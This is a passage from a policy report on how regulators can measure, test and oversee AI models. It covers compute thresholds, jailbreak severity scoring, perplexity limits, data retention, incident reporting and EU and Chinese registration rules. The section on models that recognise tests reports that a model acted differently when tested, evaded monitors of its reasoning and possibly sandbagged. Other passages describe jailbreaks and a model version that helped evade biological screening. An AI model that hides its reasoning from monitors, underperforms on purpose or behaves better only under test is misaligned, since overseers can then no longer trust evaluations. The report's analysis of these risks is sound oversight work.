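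Training compute is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the EU's threshold and well under the American one. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, so it can tell in advance which rules will apply.

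But a developer can build a dangerous model without much training compute. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index while staying below the EU's threshold. Ansari reports that the computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted because more training compute does not always mean more risk and the relationship between the two is unstable. Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways a developer can stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or having the finished model do more computation each time it answers.

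A regulator could deal with most of these by counting all the training used for a model and its predecessors. The EU also has a separate one-third rule for businesses that modify someone else's model. Extra computation when the model answers is harder to deal with because it involves no training. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. If an attacker runs it 100 times and a program checks which attempts work, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

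The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each with the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, one sixty-millionth of the number used to train it. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The EU's threshold and the revoked American one both exclude the computation used to generate answers.

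Repeated attempts help most when a program can easily check the results, as it can with software attacks and much code. A bank gains less from 100 drafts of a letter if a clerk has to read them all. A legal limit on computation per answer would be awkward to apply, since the customer decides how many attempts to make and can spread them over several accounts.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. Ansari describes the defence by Erben and colleagues as the most technically detailed. It sets out how the EU could define, measure and update its threshold, but the framework covers only training. Pistillo and colleagues want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside any threshold. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful as a "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable.

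That seems right, provided someone keeps the threshold up to date. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a regulator that wants to catch models with a particular ability would have to lower the threshold over time. A regulator that wants to cover only the few leading developers would have to raise it, because cheaper chips will push a growing number of ordinary models past it.

### Tests of a model and tests of a product

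Testing a model measures what it can do more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Evaluators of general-purpose models usually test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the test questions rarely resemble what people ask a model to do.

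The result also depends on the safeguards around the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of one OpenAI model with several different sets of safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters for dangerous biology, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. This version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, while every version with the full safeguards refused them throughout the assessment.

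An inspector who tested only the early version would have called GPT-6.2 Astra unsafe on this task, and one who tested only the full product would have missed a weakness in the model. Both results are useful because the filters protect customers who use OpenAI's service, but offer no protection if someone bypasses the filters or steals the model's parameters. OpenAI fixed the weakness after SecureBio reported it, and the new version refused every request on the task even without the filters.

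The bank's own instructions, data and tools can also make its assistant perform better or worse than the model alone. A model that answers questions about overdraft rules badly on its own can answer them well when given an accurate policy page. The supervisor therefore has to test the bank's finished assistant and treat the provider's test results as background information.

### Models that recognise a test

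Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and made it run more cleanly. A language model can pick up on signs of a test without anyone intending it to, such as an implausible company name in a simulated office or a password conveniently placed in the first file it opens. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, regulators can learn little about that use from the test result.

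OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is the company's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, Sol. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reports that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes its awareness of being tested harder to measure, because evaluators often look in that reasoning for remarks about being tested.

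A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Mowshowitz notes that Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and worries that the model might be "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. A small drop could also have an ordinary cause, such as a change in training, and SecureBio's tests also found mixed changes from earlier models. More tests of the same kind won't settle whether Astra is sandbagging if it can recognise those too.

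The difficulty is greatest for the dangerous abilities that concern governments most, because evaluators have to test them in invented situations. They can't let a model attack a real power station to see whether it would. METR, an independent evaluator, is having trouble measuring a related set of abilities. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that evaluators find those skills increasingly difficult to measure.

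A bank supervisor has an easier job because it can replay real complaints from last year with the real instructions and account data, giving the model the same kind of text it receives in everyday use. The supervisor can also check a random sample of replies that customers have already received, since there was no test for the model to detect when it wrote them.

### Versions that change after the test

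A test result also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two models it already offered. The report has new sections on jailbreaks, health answers and hallucinations. An evaluation of GPT-6 Sol from before the update may not describe the model that now has that name.

Providers commonly let a customer's software request either a dated version of a model or a general name that points to the current version. If the bank uses the general name, its assistant can change overnight without any change to the bank's own code. The new version may also be worse in some respects. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

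Choosing a dated version of a model doesn't necessarily keep its filters the same. Anthropic describes the filters on Claude Fable 5 as having an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. A wider margin catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and warned that the filters might change again in response to feedback. A security company's product could therefore stop answering certain questions even though the underlying model hadn't changed.

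Regulators could require providers to give every combination of model and filters its own version number, and to warn businesses before changing it. The bank could then rerun its 500 old complaints on the new version before switching. But a provider making an emergency repair to a filter can't wait for thousands of businesses to finish their tests. A sensible rule would let the provider make that repair immediately and notify customers at the same time, so they could retest afterward.

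### How much testing rare failures require

Even if the model never changed, one with a good average score could still make errors that matter in a business with millions of customers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

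The choice between these two measures could decide whether a product is legal. If a law required 95%, all five models would pass on single tries but fail on consistency, where the best of them scored 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do given several attempts and what it did every time.

These error rates are probably higher than a business would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a bank that sends only text might see considerably fewer errors. The exam shows that leading models can be inconsistent at simple tasks, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any particular product.

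An inspector who wants that rate has to estimate it from a sample. If a model fails on a share p of requests, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. An inspector who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The figures for Utah's acne pilot are based on this rule of thumb.

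A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a large provider. If customers send the model 10 million requests a day, 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 10,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and would still allow ten failures a day. If one test fails, the inspector needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

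Running 3 million tests at a penny each would cost an affordable £30,000. Deciding which answers are wrong would cost much more. A person who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Another model could do the first check and pass doubtful answers to staff, but it would have to catch nearly all the failures, including kinds nobody had thought of.

A single business needs far less testing. If the bank's assistant handles 2,000 complaints a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means two wrong answers a day, which the bank could probably correct when customers got back in touch. So 3,000 tests may be enough for one bank's complaints, even though they are too few to support a strong claim about the model as a whole. They would not be enough for a hospital that used the model to calculate drug doses, because two wrong answers a day could kill someone.

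A rule that allowed no failures in 3,000 tests would also be harsh. A product with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have about a 78% chance of failing at least once. The supervisor could instead take a larger sample and allow a few failures, as factory inspectors often do.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble what customers send. If the inspector draws 3,000 complaints from January and a new type of account opens in March, the sample contains no questions about it. Live requests would include those questions, and a provider that receives 10 million requests a day gets 3 million in about seven hours, but it doesn't know which of its answers were wrong.

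For the worst failures, the bank can often avoid relying on statistics. An inspector can read the code that restricts account statements to the address on file and try to break it, without testing 3 million replies from the model.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Random sampling is of little use against attackers, who deliberately look for failures and repeat the ones they find. A filter that stops 99.99% of dangerous requests offers little protection once someone publishes a wording that gets through every time. Regulators therefore need a method for judging how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of one in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5.

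The draft covers only hacking, and sorts jailbreaks into five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (the letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
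- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the assessor rates it CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it for a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. The assessor might also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to fix.

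The draft gives regulators and companies a shared vocabulary. It distinguishes a trick that gets a model to explain a well-known flaw from one that gets it to write new attacks on demand. A news report might call both "a jailbreak". A law could also base reporting deadlines on the draft's levels, for example by giving a provider a day to report a CJS-4 jailbreak and a month to report a CJS-1.

However, a jailbreak's score can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Open-weight models probably lower scores too, since a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers less if they can already get the same help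 from GLM-5.3.

It is reasonable for severity to fall in this way, but a provider's legal duties would then depend partly on what its competitors had released. The score for how easily attackers can obtain a jailbreak is zero if the technique takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person found it and kept it confidential, but it reaches the maximum once the technique is public. A regulator that allowed more time for low scores would therefore have to act quickly whenever a confidential technique leaked. A law could deal with both problems by fixing the date of assessment and requiring a new assessment when circumstances change.

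Before a regulator attaches penalties to the levels, several assessors should score the same jailbreaks independently to see how often they agree. Someone other than the provider would also have to make the final decision, since Anthropic has an interest in how its own failures rank. The scale can grade only jailbreaks that someone has already found, so a model with no known jailbreaks may be secure, or nobody may have tried hard to break it.

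### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a criterion that comes from the training process and measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

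To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text one token at a time and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

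OpenAI released figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. If a developer learns to match an older model's predictive accuracy with a tenth of the computing power, a compute threshold may miss the new model, but its perplexity will be about the same.

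Perplexity describes only the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results and teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

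Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic was concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic was also concerned, Lorica reports, that developers could find better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

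A developer could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, which would make it appear to be the worst possible model. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but would have to read the training code and examine the data to catch subtler versions. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a developer had cheated or just adopted an unusual way of training.

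Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their perplexity figures, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts. They support limits on perplexity as one part of a wider agreement, if an independent body decides whether developers have complied.

Perplexity is not a useful criterion for most businesses, whatever its value for slowing the leading developers. A supervisor cannot learn from it whether an assistant will state the right deadline for a complaint. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem, listing among the proposal's weaknesses that perplexity is far removed from evaluations people can act on.

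Other new measures describe the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. A government could use them to notice that a company was automating its research faster than it was learning to supervise the results, although nobody yet knows what level would be too high.

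### Which criteria can bear a legal duty

The law currently requires tests, mostly without setting a pass mark. A provider can face penalties for skipping a test or ignoring its own standard. But signatories of the EU's Code of Practice set their own limits on risk, so two of them could find the same danger and reach opposite decisions about whether to release a model without either breaking the Code.

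For dangerous abilities, it would be premature to replace this with a single public score, because the tests change too quickly and models may recognise them. A test result can still trigger closer scrutiny, as it already does within OpenAI. The company increased monitoring because it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. A regulator could require outside testing of any model that reached such a level, and could use training compute to find models nobody had tested yet. Perplexity could serve the same purpose if developers agreed on how to measure it. A serious jailbreak could trigger an urgent report.

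The law can also impose firm duties that don't depend on an exact measure of danger. It can require a provider to keep a record of its tests, let outsiders repeat them, and tell businesses when a version changes. An inspector can establish whether the provider did each of these things, and the difficulty of measuring danger would be a poor excuse for not doing them.

Pass marks are most realistic for finished products with a narrow job. A bank supervisor could require that a bank's assistant give the wrong complaints deadline in no more than one case in 1,000. The supervisor would choose the test complaints, and the assistant would run with the bank's own instructions and data. The bank would repeat the test after any change to the model, the filters or its policy pages. Supervisors could write similar rules for many other routine tasks, but they would first have to know which businesses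 use a model for those tasks.

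## Whether regulators can see how businesses use the models

Most supervisors lack information on how businesses use AI models, even in finance, where firms are used to filing reports. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of the roughly 120 authorities that answered a question about the data they collect, only 24% gathered data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

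The authorities knew even less about the industry's AI suppliers. Only 18% of them collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI companies, although 69% of the survey's respondents used OpenAI's models. Among financial firms the share was 76%. Respondents could name several providers, so an OpenAI outage wouldn't necessarily stop most of the industry from working. But one faulty update could affect many firms at once, and few supervisors could identify them.

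Asking firms would not always give supervisors the information they need. Of the firms that answered a question about bias, 65% did not monitor their AI models for it, so they would have had no monitoring results to share. Only 5% of authorities collected data on discrimination by AI models.

Regulators in rich countries may see somewhat more of how businesses use the models. About three in five of the authorities surveyed were in emerging or developing economies, where regulators reported tighter limits on money and expertise. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), so some authorities may have started collecting data since then.

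### Who holds which records

A regulator might want to know which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm results. Each company in the supply chain holds part of this information. In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) use roughly these categories to work out who has what.

| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
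| Model provider | Customer accounts, changes to the model and its filters, and requests and replies for as long as it keeps them | What a business did with a reply, and whether it harmed anyone |
| Cloud reseller | Bills, the volume of use, and sometimes the requests | The purpose of the product, and the reasons for the model's behaviour |
| Downstream business | The product's purpose, its instructions to the model, customer records and complaints | The training data, and the experience of other businesses with the same model |
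| Person affected | The outcome | Often, any sign that a model played a part |
| Regulator | Complaints, inspection results, and reports the law requires | The model and version behind each complaint |

Even finding the stored requests can be difficult. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's most capable models through two services. Anthropic handles the stored data from one, Claude Platform on AWS, but data from the other, Amazon Bedrock, stays in Amazon's systems. An investigator who knew only that a bank used Claude through Amazon could ask the wrong company for the records.

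A customer of the bank has even less information. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* says that when a business builds an app on Claude, the business is the "controller", the party responsible under data protection law for deciding how to use personal data. A customer who wants to know what happened to their data therefore has to ask the bank first.

Open-weight models spread usage records even more widely. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that collecting data would be difficult if many businesses and individuals ran these models on their own hardware.

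Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these records because one set alone may not reveal a link between a model's behaviour and a harm. For example, 50 lenders might each handle 400 loan applications a month and normally uphold complaints about 1% of them, or four a month. If a new version of a model starts leaving important details out of its summaries and the rate rises to 1.5%, each lender would uphold six complaints instead of four, a difference that often arises by chance.

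If all 50 lenders use the new version, the total rises from about 200 upheld complaints a month to 300, far too large an increase to attribute to chance. But each lender sees only its own complaints. The provider serves all 50 and knows when it changed the model, but it doesn't see the complaints. An ombudsman might see a large share of them without knowing that the lenders use the same model.

The pattern is harder to find if only five lenders have switched to the new version. The total then rises from 200 to about 210, which would give an ombudsman no reason to investigate. If the ombudsman knew which five had switched, it could compare their complaints with earlier months and find about 90 over three months instead of the expected 60. It would need the name and version of the model behind each complaint, but not the text that customers or lenders had sent to the model.

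### What providers publish

Model providers could fill some of the gap by publishing more about who uses their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of public information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The developers were most secretive about their training data, computing power, how customers use their models, and the effects of that use.

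The items on use and its effects are close to what a regulator would ask for. They include how much people use a model, how that use divides between consumers and businesses, and which five businesses and five government contracts account for the most use. They also include how often the developer enforces its usage policy and whether it discloses cases of misuse.

The scores fell partly because Wan and colleagues changed many of the index's items and, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The index measures only public information, so an authority with legal powers may know more than the scores suggest.

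Selling to businesses doesn't seem to require this much secrecy. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. The top three are smaller players in this market, and a list of OpenAI's major customers might be more valuable to rivals than a list of theirs. Still, IBM scored 95, so a large company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least, and suggest that governments consider whether to require it.

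Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies of how people use their models. In one common design, a model reads each conversation and writes a short description without names or other personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, discards groups that come from too few people, and reports the size of each remaining group. A reader can learn what share of conversations concerned job applications without seeing any of them.

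A provider's study of its own business traffic is useful for finding uses that nobody had thought to ask about. If 3% of that traffic involved ranking job candidates, an employment regulator would have a reason to ask recruiters about it. But the regulator would not learn which recruiters to ask or whether the rankings were fair. The privacy rule that removes small groups can also remove the rare uses that would worry a regulator most. The provider also decides which conversations to include and how to describe them, so outsiders have to trust its account of its own product.

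Researchers can avoid relying on the provider by asking people to donate their conversations. Stein and colleagues cite WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, but warn that people who know they are sharing may not be typical users. The method also suits individuals better than businesses, because a bank can't simply donate its customers' account details.

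Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts how much each industry uses the models, with industries classified by the standard codes that statistics offices already use. This would show, for instance, whether hospitals depend heavily on one model. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer its surveys.

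Privacy is a minor concern with totals like these. Trade secrecy matters more, because a rival could use them to see which industries a provider had not yet reached. A statistics office could address this by combining several providers' figures before publishing them. The larger problem is that an industry code describes the customer rather than the task. Usage by a software company that sells a diagnosis tool to hospitals would count as software, and a bank's total would mix loan decisions with marketing emails.

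### Keeping requests for 30 days

Anthropic now keeps more of what business customers send to its strongest models. Before June 2026, some customers had "zero data retention" terms, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

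Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a thief using a company's account can look like an employee until someone compares the traffic with the company's usual pattern.

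Customers with zero-retention terms had to accept data storage to use the new models, or stay on older models under their existing terms. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how they could switch storage on for one part of their account. Customers with zero retention through Microsoft's Azure needed a separate subscription.

Companies in regulated industries had to do more than change a setting. They told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, such as confidential legal advice or drug safety reports.

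Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

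Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business applications without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that 30-day retention is still the default for everyone else and now also applies to Fable 5.2. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced its own system for monitoring safety without keeping prompts or answers.

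Keeping data for thirty days is reasonable for catching hackers, but someone refused a loan in March may not complain until May. Anthropic keeps data longer for a safety investigation or when the law requires it, but it is unlikely to investigate a loan decision it doesn't know about. Requiring the lender to keep the request, the reply and the model's version with the loan file would be more useful, and would not give anyone new access to the applicant's data.

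Storing the data with the customer could help a bank supervisor, who already has the right to inspect the bank. It may help the AI Office less, because under the EU's Code of Practice a provider reports only the incidents it learns about, and it may learn of fewer if the warnings go only to the customer. Regulators could fix this by requiring customers to pass on confirmed cases of serious misuse.

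Giving governments direct access to the text would go much further, and Stein and Dunlop are wary of it. They write that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, and they compare the most extreme version to the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. A bank's customers would have less to fear if a supervisor asked for 200 complaint files than if it had a permanent connection to the bank's chat assistant.

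### Incident reports

The EU, California and New York have all adopted some form of incident reporting for model providers. This requires much less data than storing every request, since a company only has to describe the cases that went wrong. Stein and colleagues found that accident investigation has sharply reduced deaths in transport, though only in high-income countries, and that incident reports in healthcare work best when they lead to standard corrective actions.

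A count of incidents means little without a measure of use. Suppose an authority receives 40 reports about Model A and 10 about Model B, but Model A handles ten times as many requests. Model B has the worse record, with 2.5 times as many reports per request. The authority would need the providers' usage figures to see this, and these are among the information providers are least willing to publish.

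Requiring reports can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A provider that searches hard for misuse will close more accounts than one that barely looks, and may appear to have the more dangerous model. Stein and colleagues warn that publishing such figures could reward providers for detecting less, and that details of misuse can help attackers. Confidential reports avoid some of this, but when governments have promised companies full confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. An authority could publish the kind of failure and the remedy, but withhold the customer's name and the wording of an attack.

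### The EU's complaint channels

When the AI Office began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, it opened three channels for complaints and tips (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). One is for businesses that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model. For example, a bank that built a complaints assistant on such a model could use this channel to report that the model's provider had broken the Act. Grounds for complaint include missing technical documentation, withheld information about the model, and, for the most advanced models, failure to evaluate risks (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*).

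Some of these breaches are much easier to report than others. Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, a complaint must set out the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the business thinks the provider infringed them. A bank knows whether it received the documentation it asked for, but it would struggle to explain why a provider's risk evaluation was inadequate, because the provider holds the evidence. Regulators will therefore probably receive useful complaints about paperwork but few about the models themselves.

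A hospital that bought a finished tool didn't build an AI system on the model, so it would have to persuade the tool's maker to complain. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* would not help, because it excludes the duties of model providers. It covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose supplier also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. A customer who thinks a bank's assistant has broken the Act should complain to a national authority if another company made the model. The Commission has acknowledged that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

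Neither complaint channel is anonymous, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office promises to keep complaints confidential, but a provider that learned the facts of a complaint could often work out which customer had made it. A small company whose whole product depends on one API therefore has good reason to hesitate before complaining.

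The AI Office may therefore learn more from the third channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider anonymously report violations, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions. An engineer could use it to report that a provider had skipped an evaluation, which no customer could know. The engineer may be breaking a promise of confidentiality to their employer, but sending documents to a confidential office does far less commercial damage than publishing them.

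All three channels depend on someone already suspecting a breach. In the example of the 50 lenders, nobody had enough information to suspect one.

### China's register of services built on an API

China collects some of the missing information before anything goes wrong. Companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the national internet regulator. A company whose application calls an already filed model through an API instead registers the application with a local office of the regulator.

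Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications in China by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices registered 224 of those applications in September and October. At the end of 2025, 435 applications were registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the number more than doubled in ten months.

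Each application must also display the name of the model it uses and that model's official number, either prominently or on its product details page. Users can therefore find out which model produced an answer and name it in a complaint. If a model had a serious fault, officials would have a list of registered applications to check. No Western system described so far links models to products in this way.

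The register still misses a lot. A lender probably wouldn't need to register an internal tool for summarising loan applications, because the tool could hardly mobilise the public, even though its errors might matter more to people than a chatbot's. In July 2026, Chinese officials reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total doesn't show how many had failed to register, but it suggests that the market is several times larger than the official lists.

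China's criterion also reflects its government's desire to control what people read. Officials can use a list of every application that can influence public opinion to decide whom to pressure as well as whom to inspect. Another country could base its register on different uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment.

An entry in such a register could list only the business, the task, the model and its version, and the company that supplies access. It would contain no personal data from customers. The regulator could keep entries confidential and publish totals, since businesses might not want rivals to know which model they had chosen. Financial firms in the EU already have to keep a register of their technology contracts, so a supervisor could begin by asking them to add the model and the task, which would have been enough to identify the five lenders.

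Keeping the entries accurate would be more work than creating them. If a provider can replace a model overnight, the business may not know which version it used on a given day unless the provider identifies the version in each reply. If an employee pastes loan applications into a personal chatbot account, that use would not appear in the register.

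## Who answers for a product built on someone else's model

If a supervisor used a register to find the five lenders whose summaries had become worse, the supervisor would still have to decide which company must fix the problem. The lenders chose the model and relied on its summaries but couldn't see why it had changed, and the provider that changed it may not have known that anyone was using it for loans.

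### Three roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the other software people need to use it, such as a chat window. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider. A company that builds the model into a product and offers the product under its own name is the system's provider. A business that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

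One company can have several roles. A bank that builds its own complaints assistant is both the provider and the deployer of that system. If the bank bought a finished assistant from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the bank only a deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that sells a chatbot under its own brand but runs it on someone else's model. That company is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model, even if it has done modest fine-tuning.

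The developer of the model remains its provider in all these cases. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), offering a model in the EU through an API counts as placing it on the market, wherever the developer is based. But if a developer sells a model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use within the EU, a business that builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

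A system's provider has heavy duties only if the system is high-risk, and an assistant that answers complaints is not. The bank mainly has to design a new assistant so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### When a customer takes over a supplier's duties

A company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system it didn't create. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The article expressly lets the companies agree on a different division of duties only in the case of rebranding.

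API customers are most likely to take on these duties by changing a system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a company that sends a general-purpose system a job description and a batch of CVs through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered the supplier's software. The same would happen to the bank if it used its model to decide who is creditworthy.

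A company that gives all its employees a general assistant is harder to classify. Someone in human resources might ask it to summarise CVs, then to compare the candidates' skills, and still rank the candidates by hand. If that were enough to make the company a provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary employers would become providers without having built anything. Mayer Brown reports that, in draft guidance from May 2026, the Commission treats pointing a person to relevant data as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation as decisive. A plain summary might therefore be acceptable, but a comparison that identified the stronger candidate probably would not be. An AI agent could also start screening candidates during a broader task, and Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to a purpose that nobody chose.

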